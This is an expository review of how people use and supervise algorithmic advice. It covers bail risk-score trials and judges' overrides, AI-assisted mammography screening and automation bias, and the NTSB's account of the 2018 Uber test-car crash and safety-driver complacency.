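Giving judges the score appears to have prevented fewer than two errors per hundred cases, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way for groups of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used updated outcomes and adjusted for differences between defendants, also found no significant change in errors, whether the outcome was a new crime, a violent crime or a missed court date. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

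One reason for a small benefit could be that the score overlaps with what the judge already knows. The PSA is based almost entirely on criminal history, which a prosecutor may describe at the hearing anyway.

### The score without the judge

The formula never set bail by itself in the trial, so its decisions can't be compared directly with the judge's. In the group without scores, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail. Researchers can tell from their records how they behaved, and therefore how often the formula would have been too harsh. The judge also imposed cash bail on 89 people against the formula's recommendation, and anywhere from none to all of them might have committed crimes on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the range between these extremes and narrow it with information from the group with scores.

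Even with this uncertainty, the formula alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on significantly more people than the judge did, with no clear reduction in misses. Whether the judge or the formula is better depends on how bad each error is. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge is better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. In the earlier version, the threshold is 0.35 if only violent crime counts. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which is better. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

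They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model now well behind the best ones, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and imposed more unnecessary cash bail. But it didn't see the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said, so the comparison partly reflects the judge's additional information.

Finally, they looked for a rule about when to show the judge the score at all. The best simple rule was to show it only for people with fairly high ratings on both scales and a flag for violence, which would have reduced errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

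### A second trial, with harsher judges

In 2026, Imai and colleagues analysed a newer trial covering 9,855 people in four Utah counties, where the score made a larger difference to decisions. Judges there made the first bail decision from files, with no hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA recommended. They released 18% of people without cash bail when they didn't see the score and 24% when they did. Even then, in 46% of all cases they required cash bail although the recommendation was to release the person without it.

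Because the researchers had the same files as the judges, they could address the selective labels problem in another way. They assume that among defendants with the same information on file, a judge's decision is unrelated to how the defendant would behave. They can then use the defendants whom judges released to estimate how similar defendants on whom judges imposed bail would have behaved if released. No data can prove this assumption, but it is easier to believe where no defendant or lawyer speaks to the judge. In Dane County, the researchers did not know everything the lawyers had said, so the 2020 analysis, which relied on a similar assumption for some of its results, included tests of how much hidden information could change them.

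With this assumption, Imai and colleagues can also ask what cash bail achieves. They divide defendants into four groups:

| Group | On release without cash bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Hopeless | New crime | New crime |
| Backlash | No new crime | New crime |

Cash bail prevents a crime only in the preventable group. A risk score cannot separate this group from the hopeless group, because both would offend if released. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would estimate how likely a person is to belong to each group, but have not built one.

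Whether showing judges the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is in itself. Judges who saw the PSA imposed cash bail less often, so their decisions look better the worse one thinks cash bail is. Someone who thinks cash bail does little harm may prefer the decisions made without the PSA.

### Do overrides improve on the algorithm?

The largest study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges from 2016 to 2020 in a mid-Atlantic city with its own risk tool. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

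A judge may override a tool because of a preference for releasing more or fewer people, or because of a different view of who is risky. Angelova and colleagues isolate the second reason by holding the release rate constant and testing how well the judge and an algorithm each tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare that judge with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores, and check whose released defendants more often miss court or get arrested again.

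Selective labels are again a problem, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges detained. Angelova and colleagues address this by using the way the court assigns cases. Which judge hears a case depends on the shift, so judges working comparable shifts see similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those people is close to the rate for all defendants below that score, including those whom stricter judges would have detained. Angelova and colleagues plot release rates against misconduct rates for all the judges and extend the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeat this for many scores. Without this step, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could be worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

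At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random.

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups were also similar in demographics, politics and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacks. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from pretrial staff, which predict more. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had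 been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

In a survey, the better judges put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to require treatment or counselling instead of money. These comparisons are only suggestive, because nobody assigned judges to use particular kinds of information.

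This result can be reconciled with the one from Dane County, where the judge did better than the formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the formula at its existing threshold, where it recommended more cash bail than the judge imposed. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in threshold by matching release rates. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges do and still give recommendations that are too strict. The settings also differed, since the Dane County judge heard from lawyers, while judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly decided from a report before the hearing began.

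### Recommendations as cover

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in 2011. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, even though the tools clearly recommended less incarceration. These findings can both be true because some of the people released without bail would otherwise have posted bail and gone home. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

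The economist Alex Albright used the Kentucky reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), judges saw the scores before June 2011, and from then on they also received recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cutoff. If the recommendation itself matters, decisions just below the cutoff should change relative to those just above it. Selective labels are not a problem because the outcome studied is the judge's decision, which is always recorded.

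*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a recommendation of lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, even though the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk. Albright attributes the increase to a change in the consequences judges face for errors. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger, but one who followed an official recommendation can share the blame.

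In the formula for β*, this lowers the judge's own cost of a miss, so the judge needs stronger evidence of risk before imposing harsher conditions. Meyer and Kuchar's model leaves out this effect of advice. Albright's results are consistent with this account but do not rule out others. Judges might also have taken the recommendation as what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to accept.

Evidence from elections supports this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct hardly changed. A recommendation to detain probably makes release more dangerous for a judge's career, because an opponent can cite it. The same tool can therefore make judges more lenient or harsher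 without improving their judgement of risk.

A risk score can also give a judge cover for a decision it didn't influence. The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* reports on interviews that Sino Esthappan, a graduate student at Northwestern University, conducted with judges. If a judge cites the score when it matches a decision already made and ignores it otherwise, a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions shows little about how much the scores influenced them.

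### How much discretion to leave

The argument for discretion is that judges know things the score omits and can weigh things it was not designed to measure. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city show that information outside the score can help. The score does not account for how detention affects a person's job or family, or predict whether bail would prevent anything.

Such values justify some overrides, but they do not explain why so many are poor. A judge who thinks the tool is too strict could apply a higher cutoff to everyone, and would then do exactly as well as the algorithm in the comparison by Angelova and colleagues. The judges who did worse were detaining some people who were less risky than others they released. Good reasons unrelated to risk seem unlikely to explain this, because the law there does not allow such reasons and the results were similar across groups defined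 by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

Uneven overrides can also be unfair. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

A court that wanted to let only the best judges override would struggle to identify them. The 62 judges heard an average of about 610 cases each, with roughly 110 overrides, and Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably. They suggest instead teaching judges which outside information is worth using, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. No trial has yet shown that this would improve overrides.

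## Advice: radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Researchers can count errors more easily in breast screening than in bail decisions. If radiologists call a woman back, further tests show whether she has cancer. If they miss a cancer, it often surfaces later and a registry records it.

### Double reading and three places for AI

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes offer one about every two years to women without symptoms. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each examination. In Germany they do so independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. About six in every thousand women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on healthy breasts. Many countries are also short of radiologists.

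*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three ways of using AI in mammogram screening. The AI can mark suspicious areas for the radiologist, replace one of the two readers, or sort examinations by risk before anyone reads them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives results for the first two. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study where a single radiologist read each mammogram, having AI mark suspicious areas raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance.

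HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports a larger gain from about 116,000 past scans in the British health service, where using AI as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000. This is weaker evidence because the AI did not influence doctors' decisions about which women to recall.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI both to sort examinations and to mark images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI.

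*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the AI's marks only after finishing their own reading. The AI also flagged the 1.2% of examinations it rated highest-risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

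The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

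| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The hit rate (the share of all known cancers that screening found) rose while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, so the improvement is more than a change of threshold. It corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 2.8 to 3.0. Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity", but it is not the same as d′.

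The detection rate may overstate the AI's benefit, though. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, and that difference could be due to chance. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. Finding a cancer early can help in the first case, but in the second it leads to needless treatment. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial does show that halving the number of readings for most mammograms did not lead to many more missed cancers.

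The trial also gives some evidence of what the radiologists contributed. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 examinations that the AI flagged as riskiest. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls, an increase of more than a third. The whole AI group had only 82 interval cancers (cancers that surface before the next screening), so at most about one in five of these overrides could have let one through.

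Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, and called this influence a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who requires stronger evidence for a recall when the score is low than when it is high follows the two-threshold rule from the inspection experiments.

But the trial compared two whole procedures. No group had AI sorting without the marks, or AI decisions without a radiologist, so the results cannot show which part of the procedure helped or how much worse the procedure would have performed without radiologists. The 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, also knew which examinations were in the AI group.

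### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI used in the study.

Vara's software tagged 57% of examinations as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the assessment or reject the alert. The radiologist therefore always made a first judgement before seeing any alert, although the "normal" tags were visible in the worklist from the start.

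After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers alone could have been due to chance.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose, examination by examination, whether to use the AI software. Some read the examinations tagged normal in that software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left a higher share of cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on the AI's tag and the radiologists involved. Several checks supported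 the result, but the estimate could still be wrong if the choice also depended on something the study did not measure. MASAI is stronger evidence that AI improves screening, while PRAIM covers more hospitals and more kinds of equipment.

PRAIM also has records of individual disagreements between radiologists and the AI.

| In the AI group | Recalls | Cancers | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
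| AI tagged the examination normal, but a radiologist sent it to the conference | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious, then accepted an alert | 541 | 204 | 2.7 |
| All examinations | 11,603 | 1,679 | 6.9 |

Radiologists who disagreed with a "normal" tag were usually wrong. When they accepted an alert, it led to a cancer diagnosis unusually often. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers found this way, though the second reader might have caught some of them.

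Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. Nobody knows which rejections were correct, because the women did not have further tests. Some rejections probably spared healthy women a recall, and others may have missed a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years.

### When the AI is wrong

The screening studies used AI that was usually right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the AI is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

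| Radiologists | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment also didn't compare either kind of suggestion with unaided reading, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

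*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, made that comparison. It tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers as they read 60 examinations without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the examinations and marked something harmless in another 14. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

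False marks did not do the same damage. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that where the AI had marked something harmless, the readers' median specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 39% with AI and 21% without it, and that they reviewed the marks more quickly. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at it, but when there is no mark, they have to search the whole image. In the laboratory, by contrast, false alarms made students trust the alarm less even when it was silent. The two results may not conflict, since the students learned how often their alarm was wrong, while the radiologists had much more reason to expect the AI to be right.

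Experience protected doctors better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

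Doctors also follow bad advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a model's suggestions. For half the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so such training does not remove the problem. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training reduces it.

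Wrong advice from people may cause the same problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Why screening can still improve

Even an ideal user does worse on the cases that the machine gets wrong, so a fall in accuracy after bad advice does not prove that a person trusts the machine too much. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the ideal inspector catches 88% of faulty parts with or without the tester. But the cutoffs imply that the inspector catches only 57% of the faulty parts that the tester missed. That drop of 31 percentage points is almost the same as the one Taib and colleagues measured. The tester is still worth having, because the inspector rejects fewer good parts with it.

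The overall result therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Taib and colleagues' test, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If readers lose 32 points on those, they have to gain about 17 points on the other 26 to offset the loss. If an AI misses only one cancer in ten, a gain of 3.6 points on the rest is enough. Experiments on automation bias include many machine errors because with fewer they would need thousands of cases to measure the effect. This makes them a poor guide to the size of the harm in practice, though they are good evidence that it exists.

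The procedures in the screening studies also limit the harm one misled radiologist can do. In MASAI, two radiologists still read the riskiest examinations, and difficult cases went to a consensus meeting. In PRAIM, the alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the image, so it could not discourage the initial search. But the "normal" tag could lead radiologists to search less, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that tag, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor alert. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may even help with examinations tagged normal, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

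Screening with AI can find more cancers in total and still miss some women's cancers that a radiologist would have spotted without it. MASAI compares group totals, so it cannot identify the women this happens to.

### Assigning each case to the machine or the doctor

Radiologists can also make too little use of good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and that the radiologists showed "automation neglect", giving the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the two judgements as more independent than they were, although both came from the same X-ray.

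Neglect and automation bias can occur in the same person. A radiologist who moves their assessment halfway towards every AI prediction gets only part of the benefit when the AI is right and still makes extra mistakes when it is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's predictions better, each case should usually go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. For example, suppose an AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 X-rays and unsure about the other 400.

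| Who decides | Correct when AI is confident | Correct when AI is unsure | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 95% | 85% | 910 |
| AI alone | 98% | 75% | 888 |
| Radiologist who sees every prediction | 96% | 84% | 912 |
| AI when confident, otherwise radiologist alone | 98% | 85% | 928 |

The radiologist who sees every prediction overrules the AI too often when it is confident and follows it too often when it is unsure. If the AI instead decides the cases where it is confident and the radiologist reads the rest without seeing its predictions, neither error can occur, and the radiologist reads 400 X-rays instead of 1,000. An ideal radiologist who saw every prediction would do at least as well, so the argument for dividing the cases depends on how people actually use advice. It also depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

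The closest evidence from screening is a calculation from the PRAIM data, in which Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the group without AI, nearly the same gain as before, and recalls would have been 15% lower rather than 2.5% lower. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read. But screening would have missed the 20 cancers that they found despite a "normal" tag. Somebody also has to choose the score below which no radiologist reads an examination, and a fault in the AI could go unnoticed for longer if no radiologist saw those images.

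Language models raise the same question. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little from access, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked GPT-4 poor questions. Written cases don't require examining a patient or deciding what to ask, so the result does not show that GPT-4 could have replaced the doctors in a clinic.

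### Changes in trust and skill over time

Doctors' use of AI changes as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking less carefully. The override rate cannot show which, because either would lower it. Mortality did not change, but it is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy.

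Another worry is that doctors who rely on AI will become worse at working without it. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

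A fall of six points in three months would be serious if AI had caused it. But the study did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so differences between the patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the fall. It also did not test whether the doctors recovered after working without AI for a while. The result is a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it is not yet good evidence that AI erodes skill. Sánchez's review includes no comparable study of mammography.

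## Supervision: the safety driver in Uber's 2018 test-car crash

A radiologist who gets bad advice can look at the image again, but someone supervising a moving machine such as a car may have only a few seconds to notice an error and correct it before it does harm. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

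Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental system that did all the driving on routes the company had mapped. The operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. In Baum and Laux's terms she was a "switch", because the car kept driving even if she did nothing.

### The last six seconds

The car used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and it detected Herzberg well before it hit her. But its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

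| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
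| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle again, now fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel |

The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

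The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of that kind of object, and it discarded the past positions whenever the label changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators often encountered such pedestrians.

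Another design choice kept the car from braking hard once the software had recognised the emergency. Because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, the software waited for one second if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert her. If braking at the 7 m/s² limit could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

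In signal detection terms, Uber set a strict threshold for emergency braking and relied on the operator to deal with the misses. Police tests found that the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, so from 43.2 mph it could have stopped in about 21 metres. It had about 22 metres left, so full braking at that moment might just have prevented the crash, though real brakes take time to reach full force. The software's limits ruled this out, because it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second and would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach even its own maximum.

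### The time budget

At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second. If a person needs three seconds to retake control, the car travels about 54 metres before braking starts, and then needs another 18 metres or so to stop.

Three seconds is a realistic allowance for a driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to nearly 20. People took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time when the situation was urgent.

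The Tempe car was travelling at almost 45 mph, or 20 metres a second. If a distracted operator had braked three seconds after a warning, the car would have covered 60 metres before braking and another 22 while stopping. The table shows what would have happened if the warning had come at various points.

| Possible moment for a warning | Seconds before impact | Metres to impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
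| Radar first detects an object | 5.6 | 107 | Stops with 25 metres to spare |
| The car comes out of a bend | 3.9 | 74 | Hits her at about 27 mph |
| The software recognises an emergency | 1.2 | 22 | No braking before impact |
| The alert actually sounds | 0.2 | 4 | No braking before impact |

Only the earliest warning would have been enough, but it was not justified at that point because the software had identified a vehicle outside the car's path. A system that sounded an alert for every such object would do so constantly, and the laboratory experiments on false alarms suggest that operators would soon stop trusting it.

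An operator who is already watching the road can brake without waiting for a warning. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg and that the street lighting was good enough for a driver to see her. Even an attentive driver might have missed her while the car was still in the bend. After the bend, the NTSB calculated, the driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. This estimate is cautious because it allows about two seconds for stopping, as if the car stayed at full speed while braking. Based on distance alone, the driver could have braked about a second later. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

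The operator was not paying attention. According to records from her phone, it was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands.

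Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's warning system would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for a typical distracted driver. But its automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a stake in the result. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, supported Volvo's finding. In that test, the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

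Until autumn 2017, each test car also carried a second person, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave the note-taking to the driver, which let it run more cars. A second person could have spotted a hazard, and the driver would have found it awkward to watch television in front of them.

Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, mostly after someone had reported a problem. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in the crash.

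After the crash, Uber reversed most of these decisions. It put two people in each car, kept Volvo's braking on, stopped delaying emergency braking and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It also cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

### Why people stop watching

Researchers had predicted this kind of failure for decades. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did not recover over the rest of the two-hour session. Part of the decline in such tasks occurs because people learn how rare the signals are and need stronger evidence before reporting one, rather than because they become worse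 at detecting them. Either change would make a safety driver more likely to miss a hazard.

Unlike Mackworth's participants, those in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's (1993) experiment had a machine to rely on. They steered and managed fuel in a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so the problem arises when monitoring competes with other work. The NTSB cites this experiment in its account of "automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails.

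Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why designers keep creating such jobs. They automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the automation is working. The person gets less practice than before but has to take over in the hardest situations. The operator in Tempe had this kind of monitoring job, although skill was not the difficulty in her case because all she had to do was brake. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

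This research explains drifting attention better than it explains why someone would start streaming a show before setting off, since Mackworth's participants were trying to pay attention. The NTSB nonetheless calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is plausible, because few people would watch television while driving an ordinary car through a city, and the 18 other cases suggest that she was not the only one tempted.

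### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people monitor reliable machines poorly, they might cope worse with failures when more of a task is automated. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

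Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that this pattern comes from simple laboratory tasks and does not predict what happens in complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. They compared these four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. More automation improved routine performance in one of the five experiments, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in three. The nuclear operators became more aware of the situation with more automation, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

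This is a good reason not to apply the laboratory results directly to a control room or a cockpit. It is weaker evidence against the claim about failures, because only one of the five experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people took over after a failure. That experiment found no effect of the degree of automation, but a single null result is not strong evidence that there is none. In a 2020 reply to a later paper by Jamieson and Skraaning, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that it also had not properly tested the claim about failures.

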